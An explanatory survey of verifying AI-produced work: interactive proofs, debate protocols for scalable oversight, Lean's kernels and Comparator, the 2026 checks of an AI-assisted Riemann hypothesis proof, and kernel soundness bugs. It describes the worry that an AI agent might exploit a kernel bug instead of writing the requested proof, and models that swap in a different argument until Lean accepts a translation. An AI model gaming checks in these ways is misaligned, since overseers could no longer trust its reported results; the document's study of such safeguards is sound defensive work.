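If the formula had a satisfying assignment, the correct polynomial in step 1 would not add up to zero, so the prover would have to send a wrong one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the wrong polynomial almost always gives a wrong value at a random point. The prover must then defend that value in the next round. After the last round, the verifier computes the final value itself, which would expose a wrong one. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 three-entry clauses,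 the exchange takes 300 rounds. With arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 10⁻⁸⁶.

The honest prover may still need exponential time, so this protocol doesn't make hard formulas easy to settle. Some tools use interactive proofs in cases where the prover's work is manageable. One is *iSMC* (2026), a program that tests whether a system's design has a required property and certifies its answers this way.

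Probabilistically checkable proofs reduce how much of a proof the checker has to read. By the PCP theorem, anyone with an ordinary certificate for an NP problem can re-encode it so that a checker needs to look at only three randomly chosen bits. The encoding spreads any mistake so widely that a proof of a false statement fails with at least a fixed probability, regardless of its length, and repeating the check makes accepting one less likely. But the prover has to fix the whole proof before the checker picks which bits to read. Cryptographic methods let the prover commit to a long proof by sending a short string. The resulting systems, called arguments, are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

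Amit and colleagues' self-proving models apply interactive proofs to learned models. Such a model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is right. One task is finding greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and a proof is the equation 53 = 212 − 159. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none can exceed 53, and two divisions confirm that 53 divides both. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the guarantees as standard soundness with a weaker, average-case completeness. A badly trained model will often fail to prove its correct answers, but the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong one is still at most the soundness error.

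This approach requires a task that already has an interactive proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also trains the verifier, so it can be used on tasks for which nobody has written a verifier. But Zhang and colleagues describe its theory as addressing when the equilibria of a training game correspond to valid proof systems. Such a correspondence does not bound the errors of the verifier that a training run produces.

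### Debate

All these methods need a mathematical description of the task. For a legal contract or a research plan, the only available standard may be human judgement, which complexity theorists model as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem become false once computations may consult an oracle. The example above suggests why, since the verifier needed the value of g at a = 5 and b = 7. A formula gives that value, but a human judge can't, because they can only make sense of inputs that are true or false.

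*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using two competing models. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. If the judge is a fixed polynomial-time procedure and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. This remains true with an oracle.

For example, a weak judge can settle a dispute about how many primes are below a million without counting them. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose Alice claims 78,499 and Bob disputes it. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

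In this original version, the honest debater may need exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient protocols keep the honest side's work polynomial even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements then doesn't grow with the length of the computation. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read. For a circuit with a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough, with 20 giving the location of the disputed gate and three giving its inputs and output.

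However, Bob has to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a product of two large secret primes is itself prime. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test and know that she is wrong. But if Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none, Bob has to say which claim is false, which requires finding a factor. In this situation, called the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that a flaw exists but neither can locate it. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out a complete argument that a human could check. This requirement rules out many of the problems where debate would be most useful.

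In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob assign probabilities to Alice's claims instead of finding the flaw. Alice earns rewards for showing that a probability is too high or too low. If one of ten ranges must contain a factor and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance. Alice can't do much better than chance at showing that these probabilities are wrong, so she gains little. The paper proves that Bob can keep her from gaining on average if he uses somewhat more computation than she does, even if her argument is obfuscated.

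An honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, discovering serious flaws in a few would not reverse the majority. A deduction that fails if any one step is wrong is much less stable, and the protocol may reject it even when it is correct. An earlier preprint's main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the current version corrects.

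Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability and an incentive for one to tell the truth. Their method needs only one prover, but it works only in restricted cases. If a computation's result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change, the verifier can spot-check on the order of 1/ε answers. That works for a verdict based on a large majority of reviewers, but not for a contract that one misplaced comma can ruin. A general version is impossible, because a result that depends on every answer would require checking every answer.

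### When a person or a learned model judges

The PSPACE results assume a judge that carries out a fixed polynomial-time procedure without error. The oracle versions instead treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. They guarantee that a short debate reaches the conclusion people would reach by carefully checking the whole argument, even if that conclusion is wrong.

One of the doubly-efficient protocols tolerates random mistakes in human answers by asking several raters about the disputed step, provided that the final result doesn't depend too sensitively on any answer. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. In Freivalds' test, 20 rounds help because each has an independent chance of catching the error, but 20 judges who share a false belief can all make the same mistake. Irving and colleagues worry about this because people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe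 the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their theorems can be extended to a judge who is wrong on some set of questions.

Replacing the person with a learned model adds the model's errors to the human ones. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a trained classifier as the judge. Given six pixels chosen by the debaters, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This result is encouraging, but it is an average over test images and doesn't bound the chance of error on any particular image.

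Debate is mainly a training method. In the 2018 proposal, the trained model can answer without a debate or judge. In the doubly-efficient version, users trust an answer after training if the opposing model raises no objection. This is model-based verification, because users rely on a learned model to notice any mistake.

### Is verification easier than generation?

Whether people can safely delegate difficult work to AI depends partly on how often checking is easier than doing. In the blog post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, the view that checking solutions is generally easy. If so, people could delegate much of AI safety research to AI systems and keep the good results. Wentworth disagrees. He believes that most products in his house are worse than they could have been,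 in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them, and that delegated research would go wrong for the same reason.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that people get the idea that verification is easier than generation from NP, which consists of problems chosen because their solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

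One commenter replied that a buyer doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs, because someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one they can't understand. Others noted that the generator in the example supplied no proof. It is also hard to recognise that a number is the product of two large primes, but whoever multiplied them can supply the factors. If the producer must also provide a certificate, much of the supposed advantage of generation disappears.

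Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from an adversary. A verifier has to be right about every input an opponent might choose, and the opponent will look for one that appears fine but isn't. In this view, peer review seems easier than writing papers only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The commenter defending the slogan granted that proving arbitrary software secure is harder than writing secure software, but argued that a specific vulnerability is easy to confirm once someone points it out, which other AI systems could do. The commenter asked for an example of a vulnerability that stays hard to confirm even then. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. The commenter answered that people could still look for flaws that take many hours or much expertise to confirm. The flaws in some entries to a contest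 for deceptively written code had been fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once explained.

Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between NP and coNP. A claim that a program has a flaw can have a short certificate, but a claim that it has no flaw usually doesn't. A critic who reports real flaws is useful, but finding none is evidence of correctness only if there is reason to think the critic would have found any flaw that exists. The obfuscated arguments problem shows that even a capable and honest critic can fail to find one. It isn't quite the example the commenter wanted, since a factor is easy to check once found, but it undermines the inference that someone will find a flaw because it is easy to confirm.

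Wentworth's other examples have little to do with computational difficulty. To choose the best refrigerator for his long-term values, he would first have to state those values precisely, and he doesn't know how. A commenter observed that the problem isn't yet defined, so it can't be hard in the complexity theorist's sense. More computing power or a cleverer protocol would not help. Wentworth seems right about this, and the difficulty of stating what we want limits every method in this section that needs a specification.

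### Where undecidability ends the search

The halting problem is clearly specified, but no general check exists for it. If a program halts, running it will eventually prove that. If every program that runs forever also had a finite certificate that some fixed checker could confirm, anyone could decide whether a program halts by running it while trying all possible certificates in order of length. Eventually, either the program would halt or a valid certificate would be found. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide halting for every program, so such a system of certificates cannot exist. An unsatisfiable formula has a proof, though it may be impractically long, but any given sound proof system has no proof of any length for some programs that run forever.

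Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, a question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly.

These theorems are about deciding a property for all programs, but a checker can be limited to some of them. It could accept only programs without loops or recursive calls, all of which halt. It could also accept any program that comes with a formal proof of the required property, because checking a proof is mechanical and always ends. Such a checker can be sound, but it cannot be complete for a property such as halting on every input, because in any sound proof system some programs with the property have no proof of it.

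## How does a proof checker establish a theorem that nobody has read?

Mathematicians normally write proofs for each other and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof written for a proof assistant includes every step, so the checker needs no mathematical insight and can confirm a proof that no person has followed. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started the proof assistant Lean in 2013, and slides from its developers describe it as the usual choice for AI systems that do mathematics.

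### Statements and proof terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number → natural number". Statements are types too. As Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lean* (2026), notes from an MIT lecture, proving a statement P means constructing an expression of type P, called a proof term. To check the proof, Lean works out the expression's type and compares it with P. Compilers do something similar when they reject a program that tries to divide a word by a number.

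The form of a proof term depends on the statement it proves. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). A proof that something exists can be a pair containing the thing and a proof that it has the stated property. To prove that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2k + 1 for some k, one supplies the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. The number 1 is a certificate, just as a factor or a satisfying assignment is.

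### What the kernel does with a short proof

Here is a Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the name and the statement, and the second line is the proof. The kernel, the small program that decides whether to accept, handles it like this:

1. It checks that the statement makes sense. Since p and q are propositions, p ∧ q and q ∧ p are propositions too.
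2. It records the assumption h, which is a proof of p ∧ q.
3. It works out the type of `h.right`. The rule for `right` turns a proof of "A and B" into a proof of B, so `h.right` is a proof of q. In the same way, `h.left` is a proof of p.
4. It applies the rule for `And.intro`, which takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns a proof of A ∧ B. Here it receives proofs of q and p, so it returns a proof of q ∧ p.
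5. It compares this with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem.

If the last line were `And.intro h.left h.right`, it would prove p ∧ q. The kernel would reject it, even though p ∧ q is true by assumption, because the theorem states q ∧ p.

Some steps also need calculation. Freer and Subramanian give the example of a one-time pad, a cipher that flips each bit of a message wherever the secret key has a 1. Encrypting twice with the same key should return the original message. For a message bit m and a key bit k, the whole proof is `cases m <;> cases k <;> rfl`. The two `cases` commands split the proof into the four combinations of m and k, and `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same value. When both bits are 1, the kernel computes the first encryption as 0 and the second as 1, which equals m.

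Commands like `cases` and `rfl` are tactics, which are programs that build proof terms. Some tactics run long searches and could have bugs, but the kernel should reject any bad term they produce. The same applies to a language model that writes Lean. Freer and Subramanian call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search". The official kernel is only about 8,000 lines of C++. NP is based on the same arrangement, with the proof term as the certificate and the kernel as the checker, except that a proof term can be enormously long.

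### Axioms and Mathlib

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three of them:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- Related objects can be treated as equal. For example, Lean can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, with (5, 3) and (4, 2) both standing for 2.
- If a type has any elements, a proof may pick one without saying which. This allows proofs that something exists without an example.

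Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. This matters because anyone can declare a new axiom. A file could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. The list would show the added axiom, as well as any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

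Mathlib is Lean's community library of mathematics. In March 2026 it had 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions by 772 contributors, according to Freer and Subramanian. Authors can use its theorems without proving them again. Its definitions, such as those of a prime number or a complex function, are at least as valuable for checking AI-written proofs, because experts have reviewed them. If an AI system supplied its own definitions along with the proof, people would have much more to read.

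### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a procedure for judging claims that a theorem "was checked in Lean", in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It asks four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, without exploiting a bug in the kernel?

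Someone has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Sometimes the code leaves out the theorem entirely. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results in October 2026, and of the 290 or so that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

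Compiling a proof runs its tactics and passes the resulting proof terms to the kernel, and it can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs, including ones that delete files.

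Lean code that compiles may not prove the statement it appears to prove. Lean lets authors change notation and definitions, so a line that looks like a famous conjecture could mean something trivial. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with the program Comparator. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Buzzard also recommends Comparator for the last two questions.

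### How Comparator works

Comparator needs two files. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The person or AI system that claims to have a proof supplies a solution file containing the same theorem and a full proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as a list of definitions, statements and proof terms.
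2. It takes every definition that the challenge statement relies on, including the definitions behind those definitions, and checks that the solution uses the same ones.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It passes the solution's definitions and proof terms to the kernel.

For the result to be reliable, the challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution could have altered the challenge during compilation. The sandbox must be secure, and the kernel must be correct. Users can rely less on that kernel by adding nanoda, a kernel written separately in Rust. A false theorem would then have to get past both.

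Comparator offers less protection when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the goal is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver must supply a statement X and a proof that X is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this answer, so according to its documentation, an additional verifier, possibly a person, must always check such answers.

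### Why use more than one kernel?

The kernel is small, but a bug in it could still make it accept a false theorem. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean's developers have long advised people to run several checkers, hoping that a bug in one is absent from the others. This advice became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got good at finding such bugs and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

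According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean began to include four additional kernels in October 2026: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision and also wrote a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that every theorem con-leche accepts is true when interpreted in ordinary set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm therefore cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this consistency proof, so confidence in con-leche depends partly on that check being correct.

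A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche run incorrectly. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one program is unlikely to affect the other.

A language model wrote con-leche, but checking with it is still model-free because a proof about the program justifies trusting its results.

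### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function ζ. For any number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called its trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

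On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, in 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. He posted a four-page note with it but no conventional paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code also proves the same result for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that contain information about primes that share a remainder, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, which all leave 3 when divided by 4.

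Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the code the same day with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sutherland published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay each file through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
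| 19:05 | Check the full exported proof with nanoda | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | Check the full exported proof with con-leche | Accepted after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Compare the theorem statements using con-leche | All five matched |
| About 21:55 | Check each file with lean4lean | All accepted |

The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, although a newer version of con-leche did. These failures reflected the checkers' incompleteness and were not evidence against the theorem.

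Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University also compiled the code. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, also using Claude Code, compiled every file, listed the axioms, replayed the proof through Lean's kernel and nanoda, and scanned the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all of these checks had passed by 21 November.

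### Comparing the statement with Mathlib's

The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, as a definition without a proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ(1) an arbitrary one. This value is about −0.977, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Since it isn't zero, removing the condition would make no difference.

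Alpöge's main theorem uses Mathlib's name for this statement, but the code could have used an altered copy of Mathlib in which that name means something else. Sutherland confirmed that the code's 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Members of the Lean community also wrote a separate file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, found that the solution proves exactly the statement in that file. Comparator was still running when Sutherland updated his page on the evening of 20 November.

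The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered Buzzard's four questions in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified that the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers from other developers had accepted that file.

The checkers worked from an export because it lists definitions and proof terms as data and contains no program to run, so malicious code in the original source can't reach the checkers. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, and Lean loads its compiled files directly into memory, where a specially crafted file might corrupt the checker. The export is about 62 gigabytes uncompressed, but nobody needs to compile the 17 million lines again to check it.

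### What the AI tools contributed

Claude helped find the proof, wrote one of the kernels that checked it, and ran many of the checks for Sutherland and Rubinstein. But nobody had to rely on Claude's opinion to accept the theorem. If Claude Code had reported a pass that never happened, other people could have found out by running the same programs. Sutherland published the export, the commands and the logs. Running con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on 64 threads.

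Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a very different proof of the same generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months studying the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote in an update that readers had used AI models to look for errors and had reported several problems to him. The models' help was fast and useful, but experts still had to judge whether each reported problem was real. If the models had found nothing, the draft could still have been wrong.

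Alpöge's proof has the opposite problem. The kernels have checked every step, but the proof is 17 million lines long, so hardly anyone can learn from it why the theorem is true.

### The shortened proof

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

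Rubinstein tested the compact edition with Comparator's `--paranoid` mode, which runs every kernel that comes with Lean. After five hours, Comparator confirmed the statements, and all six kernels accepted the proof: the official one, a variant with extra protection against memory errors, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The university's computers don't allow Comparator's sandbox, so Rubinstein ran the test without it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

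According to the instructions that come with the shortened proof, readers need to check the statements, the list of axioms, and the result of compiling or replaying the files in order to trust it. Artificial Wasteland puts the statements at nineteen lines. They are identical in the long and short versions, but the two versions use different releases of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same in both but some lower-level ones had changed, and he had not formally checked that the two sets were equivalent. But the kernels checked the shortened proof from its own definitions and axioms, so its correctness doesn't depend on the original 17 million lines.

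## What must still be trusted when a proof checker accepts?

Even after Lean's kernel accepts a proof, anyone relying on the theorem must trust that the formal statement means what its readers take it to mean. They must also trust that the rules of Lean's logic don't lead to a contradiction, that the kernel applies those rules correctly, and that the compiler, operating system and processor run the kernel as written. These assumptions make up the trusted base, which does not include the tactics or the language model that wrote the proof.

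### The statement and its definitions

A kernel has no access to the author's intent, so it can't detect when a statement fails to match it. The MIT lecture notes on Lean call this danger "specification risk" and leave people to manage it.

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, on the blog Xena, is false only because it allows zero. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ whenever n ≥ 3, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to make sense. No proof of it would compile, so people find this kind of mistake when they try to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the condition had required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet it, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

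Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main theorem. Among the 38 or so OpenAI papers whose Lean code doesn't state their main theorem, one claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but is not the conjecture. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily conclude that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture, even though Lean had worked correctly.

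Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The theorem takes a few lines to state, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

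Buzzard thinks the proof Axiom's system produced is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. That makes sense for this theorem. If a definition meant to describe one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition that accidentally covered extra groups would leave the theorem true but weaker. A proof can't rule that out, so someone still has to read the definitions.

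People only have to read the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. A critic of the Riemann proof found a condition inside it that was supposed to be geometric but was defined as simply "true", and concluded that the whole proof was a tautology. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) tested this conclusion by tracing where the proof uses the condition. A misleading name inside a proof can confuse readers, but it doesn't weaken the theorem, because the kernel uses definitions and not their names.

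The blog post *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents this division of labour as a model for overseeing AI in general, in which a person checks the short, readable end of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical end. This works well for the Riemann hypothesis, whose definitions experts had already reviewed, but less well for the finite simple groups, where the part a person must check is 5,600 lines long.

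### Translating a written proof into Lean

AI systems now translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, a task called autoformalisation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a translated proof passing the checker doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right.

One of their examples is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead produced a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The valid Lean proof therefore does not show that the written proof is correct.

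The usual procedure encourages such changes because the model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the result proves the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, the easiest way to get a translation accepted is to use a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and so is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. If the paper's stronger lemma were false,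 the paper would need a correction, but the formal theorem would stand because its proof doesn't use that lemma.

The claim that a theorem is true is therefore separate from the claim that the paper's argument for it is correct. The first can rest on the formal proof and a reading of the formal statement. The second needs either a human referee or a translation that preserves every step, and the kernel can't confirm that a translation has done so. The second claim matters to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper.

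Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if such an n exists. For the equation x + y = n, no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve it. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the textbook's r does not exist. For more complicated equations, no procedure can always tell whether r exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem.

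From a stronger version of this result, they conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Like Rice's theorem, this concerns a translator that must be right about every possible text. People can still translate a particular theorem correctly. An author who defines r should normally show that it exists.

The practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta had checked the translations' faithfulness mainly with other AI models. For one book, Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find one without a fatal error. Every line had passed the kernel, and the errors were in the part that only learned models had checked. The benchmark *MathAdv* (2026) uses a language model to draft its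 formal statements, but human experts do the final review because models can't yet ensure on their own that the meaning is preserved.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Kernels are programs and can have bugs. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a public list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0. In 2026 AI models made such bugs much easier to find. People using Claude found seven in Rocq early in the year, and at least one was found in Lean in July.

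The first of Lean's July bugs could make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's release notes (2026) credit its discovery to Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who checked untrusted proofs with Comparator. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the separately written checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to two unrelated mistakes. The official kernel skipped a check on part of one complex kind of definition. Nanoda made that check, but the old copy had a different bug that let through an expression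 it should have rejected. Kumar's proof used that expression in the part that the official kernel didn't check.

People are unlikely to write such a proof by accident. Lean's ordinary front end catches the faulty definition, so triggering the bug required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejects this because someone submitting a malicious proof could write the compiled files directly, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

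On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. Nanoda's developer had fixed its gap about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs. According to Lean's notes (2026) on the August release, one of these could have let a false theorem past Comparator if the user hadn't also run an external checker. Lean's notes (2026) for September list three more soundness problems, which were also found by AI testing and have been fixed.

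### How much does a second checker help?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw little value in a second, independent checker, although Isabelle has had soundness bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), written just after the Collatz episode, he said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

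Evidence against this came two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional kernel bugs Selsam had found. The bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that people had relied on, but the result shows that a second checker can reject what the first wrongly accepts.

How much protection a second checker gives depends on where the bad proof comes from. An honest but mistaken proof is accepted only if it happens to hit a fault in each checker. Someone trying to cheat can search for a fault in each checker and exploit both in one proof. The faults don't have to be related (Lean's notes on the July fix, 2026). Two checkers therefore protect the user from cheating only if at least one of them has no fault that the cheater can exploit.

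Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing such a fault, independently of the others. Someone who knows every fault could fool one checker with probability 10%, two with probability at most 1%, and four with probability at most 0.01%. These figures depend on the faults being independent. In July, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because that part of its code was a translation of the kernel's, so running it as well would not have caught Kumar's proof. The Lean community's public test site now includes 36 checkers, according to Breitner. How much protection they add together depends on how many were written from scratch.

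No number of checkers helps with a wrong statement. All 36 could correctly accept a proof of something that nobody meant to prove.

Paulson's remedy is to put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in support for complicated definitions, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Isabelle and a related system, HOL Light, instead derive such definitions from a few basic rules. The derivations are laborious, but the small kernel checks them too, so a mistake in them can't produce a false theorem. This seems a good argument for simple kernels, but a second checker is still useful because a small kernel can also have bugs.

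### Checkers that come with a proof

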